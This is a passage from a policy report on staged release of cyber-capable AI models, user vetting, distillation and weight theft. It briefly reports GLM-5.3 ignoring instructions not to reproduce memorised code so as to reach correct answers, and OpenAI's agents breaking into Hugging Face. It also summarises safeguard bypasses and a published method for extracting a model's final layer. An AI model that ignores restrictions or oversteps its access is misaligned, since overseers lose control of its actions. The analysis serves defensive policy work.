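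A stopping rule is easier to write before launch than after it, when customers are waiting and rivals are catching up. It should specify who decides and what happens if the evidence is unclear. Without such a rule, the schedule tends to determine when each stage begins.

The minimum length of a stage depends on the slowest thing the developer needs to observe. Some faults appear quickly; Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of the model's launch in June 2026. Careful outside testing takes longer; CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the model. Installing repairs can take months.

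### Reversible steps and the final one

A provider can withdraw hosted access, although an attacker keeps any working exploit the model wrote and a competitor keeps the answers it collected. But the harm stops growing once the provider closes the account, so a hosted stage can begin on incomplete evidence if the provider can detect trouble early.

Publishing the weights needs much stronger evidence, because copies spread within days. Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 by 2 September, a few days after Z.ai published it, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026) by the Italian IT firm noze. Some people probably downloaded the model more than once.

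Good results from a hosted stage are also only partial evidence that the weights are safe to publish. The provider sees how people use the model with its filters on, but an attacker will use the weights without them. Anyone planning a serious crime has reason to avoid a monitored service if the weights are due in two weeks. So finding little misuse during the hosted stage can't replace testing a deliberately altered model.

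A developer that hopes to publish a model with strong cyber abilities could plan its stages like this. The figures are only examples.

| Stage | Group | Question | Reason to stop | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed testing | Outside testers who may alter the weights | What could an attacker add? | A dangerous ability that no open model has | 4 weeks |
| Hosted, for defenders | Software makers, maintainers, national emergency teams | Do repairs reach users? | Under 90% of sampled machines have the urgent repairs | 4 months |
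| Hosted, for the public | Anyone, with monitoring | How do people get past the safeguards? | The provider can't close a serious gap within days | 2 months |
| Open weights | Everyone | None that could still change the decision | None | Permanent |

If the closed tests reveal an unacceptable ability, the developer can still host the model for defenders and leave out the last step.

### Four staged releases

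OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator, is the best-known early case. In February 2019 the company announced four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, but published only the smallest because it feared that people would use the largest for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published the middle two in May and August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, university partners studied the bigger versions and found that many readers considered the text credible and that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company thought too low to rely on detection alone. By the final release, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

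OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size as well as by who got access. It could not take back a model once published, but the early releases exposed only the weaker ones. The plan was limited by other people's ability to build similar models. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the largest model, so for more than two months OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere.

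Anthropic began Project Glasswing in early April 2026 because its Mythos Preview model was skilled at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. Anthropic had first tested the model internally and with a very small outside group, whose feedback persuaded it to restrict the launch. It then gave more than 40 organisations access to scan their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, took part in Glasswing.

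Anthropic never formally planned to make Mythos Preview public. It intended to develop new safeguards on its weaker Opus models, where mistakes would do less harm, before using those safeguards on a model of Mythos Preview's class. About nine weeks after Glasswing began, it released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to partners. This sequence was sensible because each group got a version suited to it. The Amazon researchers' report and the government's directive then interrupted both releases. The bypass does not prove that the public release was a mistake, since Anthropic still hosted the model and could add a filter.

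In June 2026, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the US government asked it to. There may have been good security reasons for this. But a developer that didn't choose the reason for a stage will find it hard to tell customers what result would end that stage, so a firm that wants to build on the model can't plan around it.

| Model | Dates | Group | Stated reason | What was learned |
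|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | University partners; the public got smaller versions first | Fake news, impersonation, spam | The text was convincing and detection imperfect |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | April to June 2026 | Over 40 organisations, then the public with safeguards | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Widely used software had serious flaws; outsiders could get past Fable 5's safeguards |
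| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Vetted partners | US government request | A government can decide who takes part |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 to 28 August 2026 | Z.ai's customers and selected security partners, then everyone | Cyber skills grew faster than expected | No findings in the model card |

### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would release the weights in about two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company wanted to complete safety evaluations and "security hardening" first. Before the weights were released, customers could already use the model through Z.ai's API or a coding subscription, which started at $18 a month (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Axios also describes a programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

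Accounts differ on when the delay ended. noze says the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early. Cornelißen says they appeared on 28 August, and the Chinese technology site IT Home reports that Z.ai announced them that evening. The file page may have existed for three days before the announcement. Either way, the delay lasted no more than two weeks.

It is unclear what the testing found or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result. The announcement quoted by IT Home mentions two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation but gives no results. In its model card, Z.ai explains in detail how it measured the model's abilities but doesn't mention the evaluation or any resulting changes. Cornelißen writes that the company hardened the model as promised, but that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved.

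Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) notes that Irregular's later tests used the officially released version, which refused none of the 13 offensive tasks. This and Anthropic's success in getting past the safeguards suggest that any hardening did little to stop cyberattacks. Some users complained that the published model refused more than GLM-5.2 did, so Z.ai may have tightened it on other subjects, though it may have done so before the launch. Z.ai could still show what changed by running the same harmful requests on the version of 14 August and on the published weights, then publishing the results.

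Irregular found another problem that a longer stage might have revealed. It told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A ministry that lets a model change files or run programs needs to know how often the model ignores restrictions. The ministry can introduce the model in stages of its own. The model first only reads copies of documents, then proposes changes for a person to approve, and gets wider permissions only if it has kept to the rules.

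Holding back GLM-5.3's weights also achieved less than it might seem, because the model shares a base with GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. The model card attributes every improvement to later training, so a well-equipped team could start from the same base and try to train similar skills into it. Most attackers can't do this, but the well-resourced ones that worry governments perhaps can.

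The licence adds very little control. Much like the very permissive MIT licence, it lets people use, copy, alter, fine-tune and sell the model. According to noze, the one extra condition is that a company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it sells access to the model as a service and its group has had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a specific product feature or only pass requests on to another host.

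The licence therefore requires almost nothing of a small state, institute or firm. A ministry can run the model without asking Z.ai, and a local hosting company can serve it. The review could improve safety at the largest cloud companies, but they already have security departments, and the review doesn't cover smaller hosts with fewer checks. It also lets Z.ai delay sales of the model by its biggest potential competitors.

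The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash doesn't carry even that condition, since Z.ai released it under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September it had 441,348 downloads, nearly five times as many as the full model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Flash was already on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed what it was. Anthropic later used Flash to build a working browser exploit for about $20, so a plan that delays only the largest model can fail to cover the version most people will run.

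### Thinking Machines' proposal

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, set out a more ambitious plan in July 2026 in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The paper argues that a developer should consider both the model and the society that will receive it. A model too dangerous to publish today may become acceptable later, once people have repaired software and built better defences. At each step, the developer should choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports.

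The proposed path runs from hosted access for a limited group, through hosted fine-tuning and monitored public access, to open weights, though the company stresses that it need not publish the weights. Vetted defenders would use early access to find flaws and would fine-tune the model into protective tools. Vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. Monitored public use would then show what kinds of misuse to prepare for.

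Giving safety researchers access to a model's internals is a useful addition to the usual plan, because an attacker with the weights can use the same methods as the researchers. Hosted fine-tuning is also a reasonable intermediate step, but Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in it because the company sells such a service, Tinker.

The proposal is not yet binding because Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence should justify the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should pause the release and how to measure whether society is ready. The company promises a fuller framework with stopping conditions. Until that is published, two developers could follow the proposal and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

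Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines published the weights of its larger model, Inkling, at launch on 15 July. The company previewed Inkling-Small first and published that model's weights after testing was complete, as it had announced.

Before publishing, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that neither added material risk beyond existing open models. This was a better check than counting refusals, but the fine-tuning aimed to remove refusals, whereas OpenAI had tried to teach gpt-oss new dangerous skills. Such testing may be enough for models well behind the best, and the company accepts that it will need a different approach as its models improve.

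Thinking Machines also suggests that developers may be able to separate some dangerous abilities from general intelligence by choosing what a model learns. GLM-5.3 gives this idea some support in cybersecurity, because Z.ai deliberately trained it on security tasks, although it became better at building attacks than its developers had expected. If leaving out some of that training had produced a good programming model with weaker attack skills, Z.ai could have published that version and hosted the other. Nobody outside the company knows whether this was possible.

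### Whether defenders get a head start

Early access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model. If this head start lasts *L* days, and a repair takes *T* days to write and install on users' machines, then only flaws that defenders find in the first *L* − *T* days are fixed in time.

Common practice gives an idea of *T*. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, usually gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw. If they meet the deadline, it waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the repair, for a total of up to 120 days. Some makers are much faster, especially with browsers, but users can be slow. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days after a repair became available to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those under active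 attack.

The two weeks between GLM-5.3's launch and the release of its weights look very short by comparison. A browser maker with automatic updates could repair an urgent flaw in that time, but a volunteer who receives twenty reports probably couldn't. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, at launch Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and had publicly disclosed 53 of them. It would have had to disclose about 170 a day to finish before the weights came out.

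We can't tell from these figures how many flaws remained unrepaired, since a project can repair a flaw before anyone announces it. Z.ai credits its GLM models in general with the discoveries, so some of the work may have begun before August. Still, anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 on 28 August could look for the same flaws, and the projects probably hadn't repaired most of them by then. Z.ai also offers to scan code for open-source maintainers who ask, which could help more over a year than in two weeks.

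Glasswing gave its members a longer head start, about 140 days between its launch and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. If a repair takes the full 120 days, only flaws found in the first three weeks are fixed before publication. If makers need 30 days and half of users install the repair within another 55, half the machines are protected by publication against flaws that defenders found in the first 55 days. The head start therefore helped, but less than the 140 days suggest, and it helped most for organisations that started at once.

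The gap was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. In April, Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release similar models in 6 to 18 months. If Anthropic's tests are accurate and GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, an open model came that close in less than five months. Anyone who plans a stage around such forecasts should use the short end of the range and expect even that to be too long.

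Fixing flaws may be harder than finding them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model use to the companies testing Mythos Preview and $4 million to open-source security organisations. Companies can also use the model to write repairs, so these sums don't show how much support went to finding flaws and how much to fixing them. But someone has to check that each repair works and doesn't break anything, then distribute it. If a model finds tens of thousands of flaws, reviewers and maintainers could easily become the bottleneck.

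Small states and firms receive part of this benefit without joining anything. When Apple, Microsoft or the Linux maintainers fix a flaw, a clinic with automatic updates gets the fix. But the clinic gets no help with a patient database that a local contractor wrote ten years ago. Similarly, Glasswing members have no reason to look for flaws in a small country's tax software, but an attacker with GLM-5.3 might have one.

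For such systems, a head start helps only if the state's own emergency team, or a trusted neighbour's, can use the model before publication and is able to change the software. A developer that wants to help small states should give a few such teams early hosted access, tell them when important fixes are due, and check a sample of their machines to see whether the fixes have been installed. If it counts only the fixes that large software companies have issued, it will move to the next stage of release before the slowest users are ready.

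### Objections to staging

Critics can reasonably suspect that safety delays also serve commercial purposes. While Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, anyone who wanted the model had to use Z.ai's service. Early access to Mythos may also have given security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks an advantage over smaller competitors. But a developer can profit from a delay that also prevents harm, so motive is a weaker test than whether the developer said in advance what question the delay was meant to answer and then published the answer. OpenAI did fairly well on that test with GPT-2, while Z.ai has given outsiders too little information to judge.

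Exclusion is a more serious objection for the recipients considered here. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report from July that partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now need US government approval. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources dispute that. If the report is right, the US government can refuse a foreign ministry that meets all of a developer's conditions, and the ministry can't appeal.

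Supporters of staging can rightly reply that early users protect outsiders when they repair common software. But exclusion can also weaken defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards stopped leading American models from helping with the investigation, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. A developer can reduce the problem by reserving early-access places for national emergency teams and setting a date to review each exclusion.

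The remaining objection is that a rival will release a similar model anyway. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that this alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had failed to gain full control in any of its 41 exploit tasks. Anthropic's later tests of GLM-5.3 have weakened that argument, though it was fair about Kimi K3. CAISI and Irregular, which don't share OpenAI's interest in selling closed models, have since given Brockman's warning some support.

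Rivals limit how long a delay is useful, but the first developer to reach a dangerous new ability can still give defenders extra months by delaying release. When a rival publishes a comparable model, the developer should compare the two carefully and reconsider the stage of its own release. Even if the models are equal in the ability that prompted the delay, the developer may have reason to withhold its weights if its model is better at something else, much cheaper to run or easier to alter.

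## Vetting users and preventing copying through a model's answers

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it has to decide who can use the model. Some applicants may want to cause harm with it, and others may want to train a competing model on its answers. Developers use much the same tools against both: identity checks, limits on use, and logs. These tools also shut out or slow down many honest small users.

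### How OpenAI and Z.ai admit users

OpenAI has published detailed rules for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company started the programme in February 2026 with an automated identity check, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. The programme is now part of Daybreak, which OpenAI says has thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces (TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*).

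| Tier | Who can apply | What changes | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply | Reviewing code, planning defences |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on Astra or GPT-6.2 | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, checking repairs |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, plus specialised cyber models | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits |

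An individual must be an adult with a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms each login so that a stolen password is not enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI checks a government identity document and runs "know your customer" checks like those at banks. An organisation describes itself, its security expertise and its planned work. The person applying on its behalf also proves their identity and confirms that they have authority to sign. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission.

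OpenAI allows only defensive work on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. The customer can't resell access or build it into a product for outsiders. After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, needs further approval and accepts API requests only from network addresses on an agreed list.

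Admission does not include "zero data retention", where the provider keeps no copy of the customer's requests, so a ministry with secret data has to negotiate that separately. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines zero retention with automated checks for misuse. This could suit the health ministry that can't accept 30 days of stored data, if it is willing to trust a monitor it doesn't control.

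Under the participation terms, customers must tell OpenAI if their details change and immediately report any suspected misuse of their logins. OpenAI may ask for more documents, add conditions, or end access without a refund, all at its sole discretion. If someone uses a customer's login in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must pay, and the liability cap in its main contract does not apply.

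OpenAI, in *Request Daybreak Access*, accepts that these checks won't prevent all misuse. It describes its own duties much less specifically than the customer's. It says it considers identity, risk, purpose and the applicant's ability to strengthen cyber defence generally, but applicants can't tell how much each counts. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support worker told a rejected applicant that the programme allowed no retries or appeals and that staff could not explain the result. This is a single exchange and the policy may have changed, but any such programme needs a way to correct mistaken rejections.

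Much less is known about Z.ai's programme. eWeek reports that the company limits GLM-5.3's sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration copy of the application form, invites organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to explore working together. Applicants can't tell from the form what proof Z.ai wants, what it records or when it would withdraw access. These gaps matter less now that anyone with a suitable server can run the published model outside Z.ai's service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

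### Requirements that small applicants struggle to meet

A small firm can afford security keys but not unlimited liability. If an employee of a five-person firm lends out a login and the borrower uses it to damage a hospital's network, the claim could exceed everything the firm owns. A large company can insure itself or negotiate the terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms or go without access.

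Many freelancers test clients' networks for a living, which is the work Daybreak Red supports, but individuals can't apply for Red. On Blue, they get no fewer refusals from the strongest general models. They could register a company, but would then have to pass stricter checks designed for organisations.

Terms that limit access to a customer's "own personnel" are hard to apply to universities. A doctoral student may be an employee in one country and not in another, and visiting researchers come and go every academic term. OpenAI exempts government bodies from the liability clause if the law forbids them to accept it. A public university may face the same prohibition without clearly counting as a government body.

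Governments apply through a separate OpenAI form. The additional terms limit use to approved defensive work for a government mission or infrastructure that a government has designated as protected, and contractors may take part only within that scope. A large state can assign a department to manage this, but in a small state the same two officials may be responsible for the tax office, the hospitals and the power company, and one local contractor may maintain the software for all three. They would need approval for each part of that work, and if CNBC's report about American approval of Daybreak partners is right, OpenAI might not make the final decision.

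Cost is a further barrier. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised use over six months, and TechRadar reports that the programme will start with the United States. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers, but does not guarantee them money or access. A clinic in a small state may therefore have to wait while better-funded American organisations receive help.

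### Sponsors, shared teams and supervised sessions

A national agency could vouch for applicants that the provider cannot easily check. The agency would confirm that a firm exists, that its staff are who they claim to be and that it has permission to test certain systems. The provider would then need to vet one agency instead of 200 small firms. The agency could also take on some of the liability. To discourage careless sponsorship, the provider could cap the number of users each agency may sponsor and lower the cap after serious misuse.

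Sponsorship gives the agency power over domestic critics and competitors. The agency might refuse to endorse an opposition-run city or a group that investigates government spyware, or present a surveillance unit as a defence team. A second route to access, such as sponsorship by a regional body or an association of universities, would reduce this risk.

A shared regional team helps states that have too few specialists. If each round-the-clock post takes five people, six states working separately would need 30. A shared team of five could handle the first response for all six unless they all have an emergency at once, which might happen because they often run the same software. The team also needs rules for handling a flaw it finds in one member's systems, because that member may not want its neighbours to know.

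Such a team could easily break OpenAI's current rules, which restrict sharing with third parties and forbid downstream use under the government programme. The terms for ordinary customers allow sharing with OpenAI's written consent. A provider that wants shared teams to work should approve the arrangement in advance and list the states and systems covered, so that analysts don't need to ask for permission during an attack.

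For occasional work, a supervised session may be enough. A ministry could bring its tax software to a vetted operator, who runs the model and returns a list of flaws and proposed repairs. The ministry never receives a login that it could lose. But the operator learns where the software is weak, and the ministry can use the model only when the operator is available.

Some companies already sell something similar. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI is working with firms including Cisco and Okta on products and managed services that use its cyber models. OpenAI reviews these partners and helps them build safeguards before they serve customers. For a small firm with no security staff, such a service is probably more useful than its own Daybreak account, if the firm can afford it and the partner serves customers in its country.

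### Logins in the wrong hands

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had used the login of someone working for an Anthropic contractor to access Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* summarizes the report, including a source's claim that the group used the model only for harmless tasks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. At the time, it had no indication that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own systems. The other details come from Bloomberg, and none suggests that the group obtained the weights.

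If the report is accurate, stricter checks on Project Glasswing's members would not have kept the group out, since the login came from a contractor. A physical security key would have helped if the group had only a password, but not if the key's owner was willing to let the others in. The risk also grows with every extra person who has access. Suppose a programme has 2,000 organisations with ten users each, and one user in 10,000 lends out a login in a given year. The chance of at least one such case is

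1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

The number of users and the rate are invented, but any large programme should expect some logins to reach outsiders. It can limit the damage by giving each user only the abilities their work requires, ending access when a project finishes, and watching for activity that doesn't fit the approved purpose.

### What distillation copies

To distil a hosted model, a copier collects its answers to a large set of questions, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. If *tᵢ* is the *i*-th token of an answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

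−Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | question, *t₁*, …, *tᵢ₋₁*),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the correct next token. The sum is small when the student finds the teacher's answer likely.

The teacher calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it chooses one. A student that can see these probabilities learns more from each answer, so a provider makes copying less efficient by returning only text. But a copier can also use the teacher to grade answers. Just Security, a site on law and national security, reports that DeepSeek had Claude do this and could then use the grades as rewards in training its own model.

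Distillation can transfer a skill, a style of reasoning or a way of using tools from a teacher model to a student model. It doesn't provide the teacher's weights or training data, and the student may not acquire skills that the teacher's answers didn't show. A student with a weak base model may learn to imitate the form of good answers without becoming as capable as the teacher. In a White House memo of April 2026, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios claimed only that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

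The copier can also leave refusals out of the training examples, so the student may lack even the teacher's built-in safeguards. This matters most for trusted-access models, but a programme with 2,000 organisations can monitor each one far more closely than a public service can monitor millions of accounts.

A provider's best chance of stopping a serious competitor from copying a model through its answers is to notice the pattern of requests. Price alone won't stop the copying. If the provider charged $25 for a million tokens of output, a billion tokens would cost $25,000, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a leading model.

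### Recovering part of the weights

An older attack recovered actual numbers from inside a model. At the end of a language model's calculation, the network has a list of *h* internal numbers, **x**. It multiplies them by a table of weights, **W**, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

**z** = **Wx**.

A vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens while *h* is only about 2,000, so the scores can't vary freely. Every score list an attacker collects is a combination of the same *h* underlying patterns. The attacker can use standard linear algebra to count these patterns, which gives the model's width, and to recover **W** up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

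Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted parts of models through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface. The interface showed probabilities for only a few tokens, but it let users make chosen tokens more likely, so the researchers could reveal the others a few at a time. For under $20, they extracted the whole final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them.

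The attack recovered only the model's final layer, so it did not produce a working copy. In a model with 750 billion weights, a vocabulary of 150,000 and a width of 6,000, that layer would have 900 million weights, or 0.12% of the total. The method can't reach earlier layers because their outputs pass through further calculations before anyone outside sees them. Providers can block it by withholding probabilities or not letting users adjust them. Distillation is the more serious threat to a provider today because it needs only ordinary text.

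### The US advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claim that these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

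The companies allegedly spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that remove customer information. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests from countries where the models are unavailable. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes another method, in which the copier asks a model to explain its reasoning for an answer it has already given. The explanation may be useful for training even if it doesn't match the reasoning the model used.

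American developers had made similar accusations before. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, according to Just Security. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained to the House of Representatives about DeepSeek in February, and that Anthropic told the Senate in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

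The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory from it or other outlets. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who called the claims a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

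The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate. Anthropic says the same, and in July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asked policymakers in a public letter not to confuse the technique with unauthorised collection of data. But that doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Using such accounts would break a provider's terms whatever the customer did with the answers, though it is less clear whether it would also break the law. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough.

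The advisory also has weaknesses. It claims that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025, so at least some of the dates or model names must be wrong. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's targets, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. These errors don't refute the central claim, which Anthropic's account figures support, but Anthropic is a competitor and outsiders can't inspect its logs. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale collection took place. The further claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work is harder to accept without knowing how much it improved their models.

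Stopping distillation could harm small states. If Chinese developers rely heavily on answers from American models, effective controls would slow the improvement of the open-weight models that small states can download and keep. If they rely on those answers only a little, the controls would protect American companies' income without doing much to limit what attackers can download.

### Honest users who look like copiers

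Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account. A programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have to be very low to stop this kind of copying. Just Security reports that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, replacements appeared within hours. The provider therefore has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payments, matching schedules or similar questions.

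The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A small institute might show all of these signs if it buys a single subscription, shares it among five people and starts translating an archive the same day. Sharing may break the provider's terms, but it is not distillation. The institute might also pay through a reseller because the provider doesn't accept local bank cards, which makes it look even more suspicious.

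Even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest users if copiers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest users. A large company that was wrongly flagged could ask its account manager to restore access the same day, but a small firm would probably have to wait in a support queue.

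The agencies also advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The Next Web points out that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers without their knowledge. This would be especially harmful to researchers, as Fable 5's hidden switch to an older model showed in June. It could also be dangerous in a hospital. A visible block is safer, because the customer can appeal or use another model.

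Providers could reduce these errors by letting customers declare large jobs in advance. The archive, for example, could register two million pages of translation over three months and receive a suitable limit. A sponsor could confirm the project for customers without a credit history or a well-known web address. The provider should still check samples, since someone trying to copy the model could register a false project.

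### Research access without a download

Researchers often need permission to do what providers try to prevent. Someone studying safeguards has to send thousands of harmful requests, and a standard account would probably be suspended before the experiment was finished. A research agreement can allow such tests, keep the model version unchanged and guarantee that the provider won't close the account because the results are unfavourable. It should also state what the researcher must report privately before publishing.

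How much further access they need depends on what they want to find out.

| Question | Access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model answer harmful requests more often in Lao than in English? | Ordinary answers from a fixed version |
| Do the refusals come from the model or from outer filters? | Answers with the filters switched off |
| Could an attacker restore a skill that the developer removed? | Supervised fine-tuning and tests of the altered version |
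| Does the model represent a fact that it leaves out of its answers? | Internal values, read while the model runs |
| Which part of the network produces a behaviour? | The ability to change internal values and compare the answers |

Researchers can study a model's internal values without receiving a copy of its weights. They can develop an experiment on a small open-weight model, then send the program to the provider, which checks it, runs it on an isolated machine and returns the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University in the United States, already lets researchers run such experiments remotely on large open-weight models. A closed model would need tighter limits on what can leave the machine.

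Those limits matter because the internal values can reveal the weights. Many steps in a network have the same form as the final one, **y** = **Wx**. A researcher who can download both **x** and **y** for enough different inputs can solve for **W** exactly. If **x** contains 6,000 numbers, 6,000 independent examples are enough, and a few long documents could provide them. The provider should therefore return summaries where possible, such as how accurately the internal values predict whether a statement is true. If a researcher needs raw values, the provider can release a small sample from selected layers and keep a running total of what it has released across projects, so that several requests together don't provide enough data to copy a layer.

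Some studies need more freedom than a queue of approved programs allows, because the researcher chooses each measurement after seeing the last one. In a supervised session, the researcher can do this through a screen on the provider's machine, with no way to copy files out, while a staff member checks each result before release. An institute abroad could connect from a secure room at a national laboratory instead of paying for flights and visas. The provider's staff should be able to stop an export that would reveal weights or dangerous instructions, but they shouldn't decide whether an embarrassing finding gets published. An outside panel could settle such disputes and choose which projects receive access.

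## How weights are stolen and what protects them

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes every identity check, filter and log described so far. The developer may not notice, since copying leaves the original in place. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out a framework for preventing such thefts, after interviewing 32 experts from governments, security firms, AI companies and elsewhere. The report sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways to reach the weights, and describes five levels of protection, one for each class of attacker.

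### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by roughly what one operation has at its disposal.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
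| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion |

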